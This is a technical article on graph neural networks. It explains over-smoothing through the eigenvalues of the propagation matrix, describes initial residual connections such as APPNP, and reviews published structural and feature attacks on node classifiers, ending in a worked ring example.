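# Residual connections to the input features in graph neural networks: over-smoothing and robustness to perturbation

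## Graphs, message passing and the two kinds of perturbation

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for data made up of items (nodes) and the links between them (edges), such as people and their friendships or scientific papers and their citations. The network builds a representation of each node, a list of numbers, by mixing the node's own numbers with those of its neighbours. Repeating this mixing lets information travel further across the graph, but it also dilutes what each node started with. After enough repetitions the nodes become hard to tell apart, a problem called over-smoothing.

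A residual connection to the input features, or initial residual, counteracts this by adding a share of each node's original features back at every round. It also changes how a network responds to tampering with the data, and the response depends a good deal on whether the tampering changes the edges or the node features.

### A citation network

Much of the research uses small citation networks, and Cora is the best known. The version used in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) has 2,708 papers as nodes and 5,429 citation links as edges. Each paper's node features are 1,433 numbers, one for each word in a fixed vocabulary, that record which words the paper contains. Each paper also has a class, which is one of seven topics.

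Node classification predicts the missing topics from the words, the citations and a few known topics. Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labelled papers per class, 140 in all, or about 5% of the graph. Training also uses the words and citations of the other papers, but not their topics. This setup, called transductive, is vulnerable to attack because the test papers are already part of the training data.

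Two matrices represent all the data except the labels. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 for each pair of papers linked by a citation and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per paper and one column per word.

Citeseer, Pubmed and Cora-ML are similar to Cora. Cora-ML is a different extract, with 2,810 papers and 7,981 links. According to Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, the field now considers such networks too small to separate good models. A one-point gap between two models on Cora is therefore weak evidence that one is better, but a thirty-point drop under attack is still meaningful.

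### One layer of message passing

Kipf and Welling's model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), first gives every node an edge to itself, a self-loop, so that the node's own numbers enter the mixture. It then scales each edge by the number of edges at its two ends. The result is the propagation matrix

$$S = \tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\,\tilde D^{-1/2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which supplies the self-loops, and $\tilde D$ is the diagonal matrix that counts each node's edges with the self-loop included. For two linked nodes with $d_u$ and $d_v$ neighbours, the entry of $S$ is $1/\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}$. A node's weight on itself is $1/(d_v+1)$. A paper with three neighbours thus gives its own features a weight of one quarter, and a paper with 99 neighbours gives them one hundredth.

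Multiplying by $S$ is one step of message passing, or propagation. A GCN layer wraps this step in two ordinary neural-network operations:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\!\left(S\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right), \qquad H^{(0)} = X.$$

Multiplying by $S$ mixes numbers between linked nodes. The learned weight matrix $W^{(l)}$ recombines the numbers within each node. The nonlinearity $\sigma$, which usually replaces negative values with zero, lets stacked layers compute more than a single matrix product could. The standard GCN has two such layers and turns the final numbers into class probabilities.

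The simpler matrix $I + D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, in which $D$ counts edges without self-loops, has eigenvalues as large as 2, so multiplying by it repeatedly can make the values grow very large. Kipf and Welling's version, which includes the self-loops in the scaling, avoids this and reached 81.5% accuracy on Cora, against 79.2% for the simpler matrix.

Removing $S$ from the layer leaves a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that reads each node's own features and ignores the graph. The MLP is the natural baseline because the difference in accuracy between it and the GCN measures how much the edges help. In Kipf and Welling's comparison, the MLP reached 55.1% on Cora against the GCN's 81.5%. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports a similar gap for two-layer networks, 55.9% against 79.8%. Kipf and Welling found a smaller gap on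 Pubmed, 71.4% against 79.0%, so the word features alone account for most of the GCN's accuracy there.

The edges help because papers mostly cite papers on their own topic. This tendency of linked nodes to share a class is called homophily. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2022) measures it as the fraction of edges whose two ends have the same class. If edges fell at random among seven classes of equal size, the fraction would be about 0.14, and in a homophilous graph it is far higher. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025) explains that under strong homophily, even a method as crude as spreading labels along the edges from known nodes to unknown ones works. The opposite tendency is heterophily, and Zhu and colleagues give predator-prey networks and networks of romantic relationships as examples. In these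 networks a node's neighbours mostly differ from it, and averaging over them can blur the differences that a classifier needs.

### Coupled and decoupled models

A network of $L$ message-passing layers draws only on nodes up to $L$ edges, or hops, away. Two hops is short compared with the average shortest path between two nodes, which Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Predict then Propagate*, give as 5.3 hops in Cora-ML and 9.3 in Citeseer. Labels are also scarce, and in their Pubmed experiments only 0.3% of the papers had one. A two-layer network therefore has little information about a paper at the edge of the citation graph, with one or two citations and no labelled paper nearby, and the informative nodes may be several hops further out.

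Adding GCN layers to reach distant nodes works badly. Kipf and Welling got their best results with two or three layers. Beyond seven, training became difficult unless each layer's input was also added to its output. Over-smoothing causes part of the trouble. The rest arises because every extra hop adds another weight matrix $W^{(l)}$ to learn from the same few labels.

Models built like the GCN are coupled: they learn new weights at every hop, so reach and number of parameters grow together. Klicpera and colleagues objected that the two have no reason to be linked. Their alternative is a decoupled model, which transforms the features once, with an MLP $f_\theta$ that works on each node separately, and afterwards only propagates. In its plainest form,

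$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(S^K f_\theta(X)\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of hops, $Z$ holds the predictions and the softmax function turns each node's scores into probabilities. Going from two hops to ten adds no parameters. The MLP still learns from the graph, because the training signal flows back through the propagation steps. Klicpera and colleagues even found that their propagation scheme improved networks that had trained without any graph at all, when they applied it only at prediction time.

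Decoupling does not reduce over-smoothing, since $S^K$ mixes as thoroughly without learned weights in between as with them. Klicpera and colleagues' own model, APPNP, therefore combines decoupling with an initial residual. It adds back the MLP's output, $f_\theta(X)$, rather than the raw word list. For each node, that output depends on the node's own features and not on any edge, except that the graph influenced the MLP's weights during training.

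### Two ways to tamper with a graph

The distinction between structural and feature attacks, drawn in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018), is central to the question of robustness. A structural attack changes only $A$, by adding or deleting edges, while a feature attack changes only $X$, the node features. On a social network, adding a fake friendship is a structural attack and falsifying a profile is a feature attack.

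Because message passing makes a node's prediction depend on its neighbours, an attacker can also try to change that prediction by altering only other nodes. Zügner and colleagues tested this with five attacker nodes drawn from the target's neighbourhood. A GCN still classified 67% of the Cora-ML targets correctly, compared with 1% when the attacker could alter the target itself.

Every attack has a budget, a cap $\Delta$ on the total change:

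$$\sum_{u,i}\left|X_{ui}-X'_{ui}\right| + \sum_{u<v}\left|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}\right| \le \Delta,$$

with primes marking the altered matrices. One added edge costs 1, and so does one flipped word. The common price is a convention, and it hides a difference in strength: in Zügner and colleagues' tests, edge changes moved the model more than the same number of feature changes. For attacks on a single node, researchers usually scale the budget to the node's number of neighbours (its degree). For attacks on a whole graph they state it as a percentage of all edges.

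An evasion attack alters the graph after the model has trained on clean data, whereas a poisoning attack alters it before training, so the model learns from the altered graph. Poisoning suits the transductive setting of Cora, where the attacker's changes to a test paper's citations can enter the training graph directly.

In the same work, Zügner and colleagues introduced Nettack, one of two attacks that recur throughout the literature. It targets one node at a time and can change both edges and features. When Nettack could make as many changes as the target's degree plus two, and the GCN was retrained on the altered graph, it cut the share of correctly classified targets on Cora-ML from 90% to 1%.

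*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduces Metattack, a poisoning attack that alters edges in the training data to lower accuracy across the whole graph. Changing 5% of the edges in Cora-ML raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 24.5%.

Altering a graph's edges before training can do far more harm than altering them at prediction time. In a side experiment, Zügner and Günnemann altered 25% of Cora-ML's edges with Metattack. A GCN trained on the clean graph dropped only from 85% to 83% accuracy when given the altered graph. A GCN trained on the altered graph classified only about half the nodes correctly, even when given the clean graph at prediction time, because the attack had done its harm through the learned weights. A defence that looks strong against altered edges at prediction time may therefore offer little protection when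 the same edges are present during training.

On Citeseer, altering 5% of the edges lowered the GCN's accuracy below that of a baseline that uses only the node features. At that point, ignoring the graph is the better defence. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) accounts for this in its robustness score for attacks on the whole graph, which stops counting once a model's accuracy drops to that of an MLP.

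### Who the attack was designed for

In a transferred attack, the attacker designs the changes against a surrogate model, then applies the altered graph to the model under test. Nettack and Metattack both use a simplified GCN, $\mathrm{softmax}(S^2XW)$, as the surrogate. This decoupled model has two hops and no residual connection, so the attack doesn't account for any features that the model under test may add back. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the changes against the model under test itself, knowing its defenses.

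Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by type, picked seven popular ones and built an adaptive attack for each. These attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% on average, and when they targeted the whole test set, almost half of the seven defences did worse than an undefended GCN. *GPromptShield* (2026) attributes such failures to defences that rely on a single property of false edges, such as their tendency to join dissimilar nodes. An attacker who knows the property can choose false edges that lack it.

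Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, reran seven attacks against standard and defended models in more than 453,000 experiments and found that the choice of target nodes alone can distort the results. The usual selection, taken from Nettack, may include too few nodes with many neighbours, which are harder to attack. They saw only marginal differences between the transferred and adaptive versions of one attack, but they left out attacks designed to get around a particular defence's mechanism, the kind that did the damage in Mujkanovic and colleagues' study. A good score against a transferred attack is therefore provisional. Any attack, adaptive or not, can only set an upper limit on a model's robustness; a lower limit requires a proof, called a robustness certificate.

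Most of this work concerns edge perturbations. Only one of the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues examined came with any discussion of feature attacks, so there is less evidence about them.

Structural and feature attacks affect a model with an initial residual in nearly opposite ways. A structural attack leaves the input features unchanged, so Zhu and colleagues argue that a model with direct access to them should suffer less from false edges. A feature attack on the node itself corrupts what the residual adds back at every step. If the attacker corrupts a neighbour's features instead, the node's own features are intact and the effect is harder to predict.

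## How repeated propagation erases the input features

An initial residual helps only if propagation removes useful information from the input features $X$. This loss is easiest to follow in a GCN with no learned weights or nonlinearity, where each layer only multiplies the features by $S$. After $L$ layers the representations are $S^L X$, and the eigenvalues of $S$ determine how much of $X$ remains.

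### What survives many multiplications

An eigenvector of $S$ is a pattern of values over the nodes, one value per node, that keeps its shape under multiplication by $S$ and changes only in size. Its eigenvalue is the factor by which the size changes. Since $S$ is symmetric, a graph with $n$ nodes has $n$ mutually perpendicular patterns $u_1,\dots,u_n$, each of length 1, and every column of $X$ is a sum of them in some proportion. Each step multiplies every pattern by its own eigenvalue, so

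$$S^L X = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \lambda_k^{L}\, u_k\,(u_k^\top X).$$

One eigenvalue is always exactly 1. It belongs to the pattern that gives each node the square root of its edge count, self-loop included. With $\mathbf 1$ for the column of ones, the check takes one line:

$$S\,\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1=\tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\mathbf 1=\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde D\,\mathbf 1=\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1.$$

The middle step holds because $(A+I)\mathbf 1$ counts each node's edges, and those counts are what $\tilde D$ contains.

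On a connected graph with self-loops, every other eigenvalue lies strictly between −1 and 1. Karol (2026) derives this in *Exploring Oversmoothing with Householder Matrices* from the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result about matrices with non-negative entries. All the other patterns therefore shrink toward zero, but at very different speeds. A pattern with eigenvalue 0.5 shrinks to 0.1% of its original size after ten steps. One with eigenvalue 0.9 shrinks to 35% after ten steps and 0.5% after fifty.

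In the limit, the representation of node $v$ becomes

$$h_v = \sqrt{d_v+1}\;c,\qquad c=\frac{\sum_u \sqrt{d_u+1}\;x_u}{\sum_u (d_u+1)},$$

where $x_u$ is the feature list of node $u$ and $c$ is the same for every node. In a citation network, a paper with three neighbours ends up with $2c$ and a paper with 99 neighbours with $10c$. The words of all the papers survive only as a single weighted total for the whole graph, and nothing but the number of citations tells one paper from another.

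If a graph has several disconnected pieces, each piece contributes one eigenvalue of 1 and, as *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) notes, one surviving direction. Without self-loops, a graph whose nodes fall into two groups, with edges only between the groups, would also have an eigenvalue of −1, and part of the representation would keep flipping sign at every step.

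Some networks replace $S$ with a plain average over a node and its neighbours, $P=\tilde D^{-1}(A+I)$. Because $S=\tilde D^{1/2}P\tilde D^{-1/2}$, the two matrices have the same eigenvalues and smooth at the same rate. In the limit, however, $P$ gives all nodes in a connected graph identical representations, while $S$ gives them representations that point in the same direction but have lengths that depend on degree. This difference later exposed a confusion in the literature.

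### Four nodes in a ring

In a ring of four nodes, each node has two neighbours. The entries of $S$ that link a node to itself and to its neighbours are all $1/3$, so one propagation step replaces each node's value with the mean of its own value and its two neighbours' values. In this example, each node has a single feature, with values (3, 3, 1, 1) in order round the ring. The first two nodes form one class and the last two form the other.

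The first node has value 3 and neighbours with values 3 and 1, so its new value is $(3+3+1)/3$, or 2.333. The third node has value 1 and neighbours with values 3 and 1, so its new value is $(1+3+1)/3$, or 1.667. By symmetry, each of the other two nodes gets the same new value as the node in its class.

| Propagation steps | Values at the four nodes | Gap between the classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 2 |
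| 1 | 2.333, 2.333, 1.667, 1.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 2.111, 2.111, 1.889, 1.889 | 0.222 |
| 5 | 2.004, 2.004, 1.996, 1.996 | 0.008 |

The shrinkage is regular because the starting values are the sum of two eigenvectors, (2, 2, 2, 2) with eigenvalue 1 and (1, 1, −1, −1) with eigenvalue $1/3$. Each step leaves the first unchanged and divides the second by three. All four nodes have the same degree, so their values all converge to 2.

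After five steps, a threshold at exactly 2 would still classify the nodes correctly. In exact arithmetic, propagation has only made the class difference 243 times smaller, and a later layer could in principle scale it back up. Propagation does harm when something else, such as noise in the features, is large compared with the remaining difference.

### Measuring the loss

The usual gauge of over-smoothing is Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared differences across edges. Cai and Wang (2020), in *A Note on Over-Smoothing for Graph Neural Networks*, define it so that it suits the matrix $S$:

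$$E(H)=\sum_{(u,v)\in\text{edges}}\left\|\frac{h_u}{\sqrt{d_u+1}}-\frac{h_v}{\sqrt{d_v+1}}\right\|^2 .$$

Dividing by the square root of the edge count cancels the degree scaling in the limit of $S$, so the energy is zero exactly when the representations reach that limit. On the ring, two of the four edges join nodes with different values, and the energy starts at $8/3$, about 2.67. Each step shrinks the gap to a third and therefore the energy to a ninth, so the energy is 0.30 after one step and 0.00005 after five. On any connected graph, the energy after one multiplication by $S$ is at most $\lambda^2$ times the energy before it, where $\lambda$ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $S$ other than 1.

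Other papers omit the degree scaling and sum $\|h_u-h_v\|^2$ directly. This sum is zero only when connected nodes have identical representations, so propagation with $S$ alone should not bring it to zero on a graph with mixed degrees.

The exact rank of the representation matrix, the number of independent columns it contains, is a poor measure of this collapse, even though the limit has rank 1. Shirzadi, Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2026) point out in *Adaptive Initial Residual Connections for GNNs with Theoretical Guarantees* that infinitesimal differences between nodes can keep the rank full. Suppose each node in the ring has a second feature equal to 1. The feature matrix then has rank 2, and in exact arithmetic it still has rank 2 after a hundred steps, when the nodes are practically indistinguishable. The energy, by contrast, falls gradually as the nodes become more alike. The same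 paper proves that an initial residual keeps the energy above zero.

Cai and Wang note in a footnote that energy depends on the overall size of the representations as well as on how much they differ. Halving every value on the ring, without any propagation, cuts the energy to a quarter, although the nodes remain just as distinguishable. Dividing the energy by the total squared size of the representations removes the dependence on size. Halving leaves this ratio at 0.13, while five steps of propagation reduce it to about 0.000003. Because their proofs covered only the undivided energy, Cai and Wang called "over-smoothing" a misnomer for what they had shown, and left the ratio's behavior in deep networks as an open question.

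### From Laplacian smoothing to learned weights

Kipf and Welling had already seen accuracy fall with depth. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Li, Han and Wu gave the explanation that over-smoothing is named after. They showed that multiplying by $S$ is a form of Laplacian smoothing, a technique from computer graphics that moves each point part of the way towards the average of its neighbours. Nodes in the same cluster have many edges between them, so smoothing makes their features similar, which makes them easier to classify. This explains the GCN's large lead over the MLP, but repeating the averaging too many times mixes the features of different clusters.

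Li and his co-authors illustrated this on a social network of 34 karate club members, with 78 friendships and two classes. They passed it through GCNs with random weights and plotted the outputs. The classes were poorly separated after one layer and fairly well separated after two, but from three layers on the points mixed. They also proved that repeated smoothing without weights converges to the square-root-of-degree limit derived above. Because the plots use one small graph and random weights, they show that mixing can happen within a few layers, but not that it happens that quickly in trained networks on larger graphs.

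In a real GCN, the learned weights or the nonlinearity might in principle undo the smoothing. Oono and Suzuki (2019), in *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification*, extended the analysis to both. They considered the set of all representations that carry no information beyond a node's degree and its connected piece, and measured the distance $d$ from a network's representations to that set. With ReLU, the GCN's usual nonlinearity, they proved

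$$d\big(H^{(l)}\big)\le (s\lambda)^{l}\, d(X).$$

Here $s$ is the largest singular value of any weight matrix, which is the most a weight matrix can stretch a vector. Propagation multiplies the distance by at most $\lambda$, the weights multiply it by at most $s$, and ReLU cannot increase it. If $s\lambda<1$, the network loses its information exponentially fast with depth, whatever the input features were.

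The theorem applies only when $s<1/\lambda$. If $s$ is below 1, the weights shrink everything and the representations go to zero. The more interesting case is $s$ between 1 and $1/\lambda$, where the representations need not vanish but still lose what distinguishes the nodes. Oono and Suzuki found that $1/\lambda$ is only about 1.0036 for the standard citation networks, so the theorem doesn't cover a network whose weights stretch any direction by as little as 1%.

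To make their theorem testable, Oono and Suzuki added random edges to Cora, which raised the threshold $1/\lambda$ to 1.11. GCNs whose largest weight singular value $s$ was above the threshold did better than those below it in almost every configuration. When they trained a three-layer GCN without constraining its weights, $s$ did not fall below the threshold, so training can keep a network from collapsing, at least a shallow one. Cai and Wang later obtained a bound of the same form for Dirichlet energy, $E(H^{(l)})\le (s\lambda)^{2l}E(X)$, with a shorter proof that also covers Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them.

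The figure of 1.0036 implies that $\lambda$ is about 0.9964, so without weights the most persistent pattern on these graphs would need about 190 propagation steps to lose half its size. Other patterns fade much sooner, but propagation alone takes a long time to reach its limit on a sparse citation network. Oono and Suzuki acknowledged that their result applies to few GCNs on sparse graphs, and suggested that sparsity may be one reason why GNNs work well.

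### Why a little smoothing helps first

Limits at infinite depth don't explain why the first layer or two help so much, or why the decline often begins after only a few more. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) addressed both questions in *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*, using a random graph of $N$ nodes in two equal classes. Two nodes share an edge with probability $p$ if they are in the same class and a smaller probability $q$ if they are not. Each node has one feature, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_1$ or $\mu_2$, depending on its class, and standard deviation $\sigma$ in both classes. The network repeatedly averages features over neighbours, with no nonlinearity.

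The best possible error rate in this model depends on one ratio: half the gap between the class averages, divided by the spread of values within a class. Averaging shrinks both. Wu and colleagues call the shrinking of the gap mixing and the shrinking of the spread denoising. After $n$ steps the gap is approximately

$$\left(\frac{p-q}{p+q}\right)^{n}(\mu_2-\mu_1).$$

The factor in brackets is the share of a node's neighbours in its own class minus the share in the other class. If nine in ten neighbours belong to the node's own class, the factor is 0.8. In the ring, with self-loops counted, the shares are two thirds and one third, so the factor is $1/3$, the same as the eigenvalue.

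Averaging removes more noise when a node has more neighbours. With 20 neighbours and independent noise, one averaging step cuts the spread of the noise to $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 22%, of its original size. If the same step cuts the gap between the classes only to 80%, the gap becomes about 3.6 times larger relative to the noise, and the classes are easier to tell apart. Nodes in the ring have too few neighbours for this. One step cuts the spread of the noise to 58% but the gap to 33%, so even the first step makes classification harder.

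Denoising slows after a few steps because it works by averaging in nodes that have not contributed before, and by then a node has already reached most of the graph. The spread within a class never falls below $\sigma/\sqrt N$, the value from averaging over every node, whereas the gap between classes keeps shrinking by the same factor at each step. From then on, more layers only do harm. Wu and colleagues proved that this point comes after at most on the order of $\log N/\log\log N$ layers, which they put at roughly 8 for a graph of a million nodes. The formula gives only a growth rate, but it explains why the best depth barely increases with the size of the graph. It also assumes fairly dense graphs, in which the distance between any two nodes is small. In simulations with 2,000 nodes, their more detailed bounds predicted the best depth accurately, and that depth increased as links within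 a class became more common.

Keriven reached a similar conclusion with a different random-graph model in *Not too little, not too much* (2022). He proved that averaging can shrink noisy directions in the data faster than meaningful ones, and can pull members of a community together faster than it merges the communities. Both analyses leave out nonlinearities and learned weights.

Wu and colleagues compared GNNs that have a learned weight matrix in each layer with GNNs that only propagate features before a final trained classifier. In their theoretical model, the weights should not affect what the network can achieve. In their experiments on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, the two kinds performed similarly when shallow, but beyond ten layers the networks with weights did much worse. Widening the layers helped at moderate depth but not beyond it. Propagation was the same in both kinds, so it could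 not have caused the difference.

### The dispute over the cause

Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) took this much further in *The Oversmoothing Fallacy*, arguing that most reported over-smoothing is a different problem, mislabeled. They started from a contradiction in published measurements. A GCN propagates with $S$, which in the limit gives nodes of different degrees representations of different lengths. On a graph with mixed degrees, the energy without degree scaling should therefore stay above zero, but an earlier survey had measured it falling to zero exponentially. Both can be true only if the representations themselves were shrinking to zero.

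To find out why, Park and colleagues split each layer into propagation, multiplication by weights, and nonlinear activation. They built 128-layer networks with some of these operations removed and used three measures of smoothness to see how alike the nodes became. The networks were untrained, since a plain network of that depth can't learn. They tested both the GCN and the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour in the average.

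Without propagation, a GNN's weights and activation form an MLP, whose smoothness measures collapsed about as fast as those of the full GNN. With propagation alone, these measures declined far more slowly. In the full networks, nearly all values were close to zero after the first few layers. Park and colleagues call this zero-collapsing, and it has been known in ordinary deep networks for years.

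The signal shrinks largely because of how the random starting weights are set. The common Glorot scheme keeps a signal's size roughly constant through a layer that has no activation, but ReLU removes about half of the squared size at each layer, so about a millionth is left after 20 layers. The error signal shrinks in the same way as it passes back through the layers, so the early weights barely change during training, which is known as the vanishing gradient problem. He initialisation, which uses larger starting weights to compensate for ReLU, slowed the decline markedly. Park and colleagues found that major software libraries use Glorot as the default for GNNs, and that many influential studies of over-smoothing also used it.

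Their remedy combines a previous-layer residual with batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each feature to have mean 0 and a fixed spread across the nodes. They trained GCNs on eight datasets at depths from one layer to 1,024, with a lower maximum depth on two of the larger graphs. With both additions, accuracy stayed stable as depth increased. Shallow networks were still the most accurate on many datasets, but relatively deep networks were the most accurate on three of the eight, including the large citation network Ogbn-arxiv.

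This success is weaker evidence of the cause than Park and colleagues suggest. Batch normalisation would also counteract genuine smoothing, so its success cannot be used to tell which problem was present. On the ring after five steps, for example, subtracting the mean and rescaling turns (2.004, 2.004, 1.996, 1.996) back into (1, 1, −1, −1). The experiment that removes one operation at a time is stronger evidence, although it used untrained networks.

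In a further test, Park and colleagues gave every node the same input features, so that the network began fully smoothed. GCNs still reached at least 91.3% of their normal accuracy on all five datasets in that comparison, and on Chameleon, a network of linked Wikipedia pages, they did better than with the real features. MLPs and GATs failed. The GCNs could succeed because $S$ scales by degree, so after one step, nodes that started out identical but have different numbers of neighbours have different representations, which the network can build on. The result is good evidence that identical representations do not prevent a GCN from training. It is not evidence that features survive propagation, because the identical features held no information about individual nodes to begin with, and the GCNs were classifying by the graph's structure alone.

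Roth (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs*, agrees that shrinking representations explain the contradictory definitions of over-smoothing in the literature, but does not conclude that propagation is harmless. He separates two effects. A single message-passing step amplifies the same patterns in every feature column, and repeated steps let one pattern dominate. Together, these effects push the representations towards low rank whether or not the values shrink. Over-smoothing is the special case in which the dominant pattern is smooth, as it is for $S$.

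Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, tested networks that they had tuned and trained at each depth, and so avoided the main weakness of the 128-layer experiment. They compared the GCN with remedies that include GCNII, a deep GNN with an initial residual. Test accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| Dataset | Model | 2 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
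| Cora | GCN | 77.1 | 36.0 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Cora | GCNII | 76.3 | 75.7 | 75.6 | 76.3 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 75.5 | 73.5 | 58.1 | 18.1 |
| Citeseer | GCNII | 76.0 | 76.6 | 77.4 | 77.6 |
| Pubmed | GCN | 87.7 | 83.0 | 79.3 | 40.5 |
| Pubmed | GCNII | 88.3 | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.6 |

The GCN's score on Cora is identical from 16 layers on, and is about what it would get by assigning every paper to the largest class. GCNII avoids this collapse entirely, but 64 layers give it no advantage over two on Cora and little elsewhere. Kormann and colleagues conclude that over-smoothing hardly matters in practice. They suspect that deep GCNs fail because most of the distant nodes they draw on provide no useful information. Consistent with this explanation, accuracy on two other datasets fell before the representations had become noticeably more alike.

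Their measurements also complicate the claim that representations shrink to zero. In the trained GCNs, Dirichlet energy did not fall exponentially with depth, but mean average distance, which compares only the directions of representations, declined somewhat. Kormann and colleagues infer that the representations were growing longer while the angles between them narrowed. This is the opposite of collapsing to zero and closer to what the eigenvalues of $S$ predict. However, their accuracy figures can't distinguish the effect of smoothing from that of uninformative distant nodes, because an initial residual helps with both by preserving the node's own features and reducing the weight of remote ones.

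Decoupled models have no weights or activations between propagation steps, and multiplication by $S$ preserves the pattern with eigenvalue 1, so their representations cannot collapse to zero in the way Park and colleagues describe. Any loss in these models comes from propagation itself and is usually gradual on the standard benchmarks. Park and colleagues cite two earlier experiments where repeated propagation without weights caused no significant drop in accuracy, and the weight-free networks of Wu and colleagues also stayed far more accurate than GCNs beyond ten layers. Much of the steep decline in deep GCNs therefore comes from the difficulty of training them, but the slower loss of the input features follows from the eigenvalues of $S$ and happens however well the network trains.

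## Adding the input features back at every step

Adding part of the input features back at every step stops propagation from erasing them. APPNP (Klicpera et al.) is the simplest case. It has no learned weights between steps, so its output at any depth has an exact formula.

### The APPNP update and its limit

Starting from the MLP's output $H=f_\theta(X)$, which has one row of class scores per node, APPNP repeats

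$$Z^{(k+1)}=(1-\alpha)\,S\,Z^{(k)}+\alpha H,\qquad Z^{(0)}=H .$$

The residual weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=0.1$, nine tenths of each new representation comes from the neighbourhood mixture and one tenth from the MLP's output. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives plain propagation, and $\alpha=1$ gives only the MLP's output.

Substituting the formula into itself shows what accumulates. Two steps give $(1-\alpha)^2S^2H+\alpha(1-\alpha)SH+\alpha H$, and $K$ steps give

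$$Z^{(K)}=(1-\alpha)^K S^K H+\alpha\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(1-\alpha)^k S^k H .$$

The output is a weighted average of what plain propagation produces at each step, from the unchanged input ($k=0$) to the $K$-step mixture. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* treats APPNP this way, as one layer with a separate channel for each number of hops. At $\alpha=0.1$ and $K=10$, the settings that Klicpera and colleagues used for citation networks, the input has a weight of 10%, the one-step mixture 9% and the nine-step mixture 3.9%. The ten-step mixture has all the weight left over from the earlier steps, 35%.

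As $K$ grows, $(1-\alpha)^K$ goes to zero and the first term disappears. The rest is a geometric series, which sums to

$$Z^{(\infty)}=\alpha\,\big(I-(1-\alpha)S\big)^{-1}H .$$

Solving for the state $Z$ that the update leaves unchanged, $Z=(1-\alpha)SZ+\alpha H$, gives the same answer. The inverse always exists because the eigenvalues of $S$ are at most 1, which makes the eigenvalues of $I-(1-\alpha)S$ at least $\alpha$.

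This limit is a form of personalised PageRank. Ordinary PageRank scores web pages by how often a surfer who follows links at random would land on each one. In the personalised version, the surfer also jumps back to one chosen home page with probability $\alpha$ at every step, so pages near the home page tend to score higher. The matrix $\alpha(I-(1-\alpha)S)^{-1}$ holds one such set of scores for every node, with $S$ in place of the usual link-following probabilities. A surfer takes nine steps on average between jumps when $\alpha$ is 0.1, and one step when $\alpha$ is 0.5, so a smaller residual weight gives distant nodes more influence. Without the jumps, the surfer's long-run chance of being on each page doesn't depend on the starting page, which corresponds to over-smoothing.

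Klicpera and colleagues also tested the exact limit, under the name PPNP. It requires a matrix with an entry for every pair of nodes, and it ran out of memory on Pubmed. On Cora-ML, APPNP with ten steps was nearly as good, with 85.1% accuracy against 85.3% for PPNP. A carefully tuned GCN reached 83.4%. APPNP's lead over that GCN was about one point on Pubmed and 0.3 points on Citeseer, and it widened on Cora-ML when fewer nodes had labels. As they added steps, accuracy fell sharply with $\alpha=0$, but with $\alpha=0.1$ it rose and then levelled off. The best residual weight was usually between 0.05 and 0.2.

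### How much of each pattern survives

Suppose that a pattern with eigenvalue $\mu$, one of the eigenvectors of $S$, has size 1 in the input and size $z$ in the limit. The update requires $z=(1-\alpha)\mu z+\alpha$, so

$$z=\frac{\alpha}{1-(1-\alpha)\mu}.$$

The table compares this multiplier with $\mu^{50}$, the multiplier after 50 steps of plain propagation. The values of $\mu$ include 0.9964, the approximate eigenvalue of the most persistent pattern in the standard citation networks.

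| Eigenvalue $\mu$ | Plain propagation, 50 steps | Limit, $\alpha=0.1$ | Limit, $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9964 | 0.835 | 0.969 | 0.996 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.526 | 0.909 |
| 0.5 | below 0.001 | 0.182 | 0.667 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| −0.5 | below 0.001 | 0.069 | 0.400 |

The multiplier rises with $\mu$, so a network with an initial residual still smooths, damping patterns less when linked nodes have similar values. But no multiplier falls below $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$, which is 0.053 at $\alpha=0.1$. Every pattern in the input therefore survives at a fixed fraction of its size, however many steps follow, and anyone who knows $S$ and $\alpha$ could in principle recover the input exactly from the output.

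In the ring of four nodes from the previous section, the class difference has eigenvalue $1/3$. At $\alpha=0.1$ its multiplier is $0.1/(1-0.9/3)=1/7$, so the gap of 2 between the classes settles at 0.286. At $\alpha=0.5$ the multiplier is 0.6 and the gap settles at 1.2.

| Steps | Gap without a residual | Gap, $\alpha=0.1$ | Gap, $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 1.333 |
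| 2 | 0.222 | 0.440 | 1.222 |
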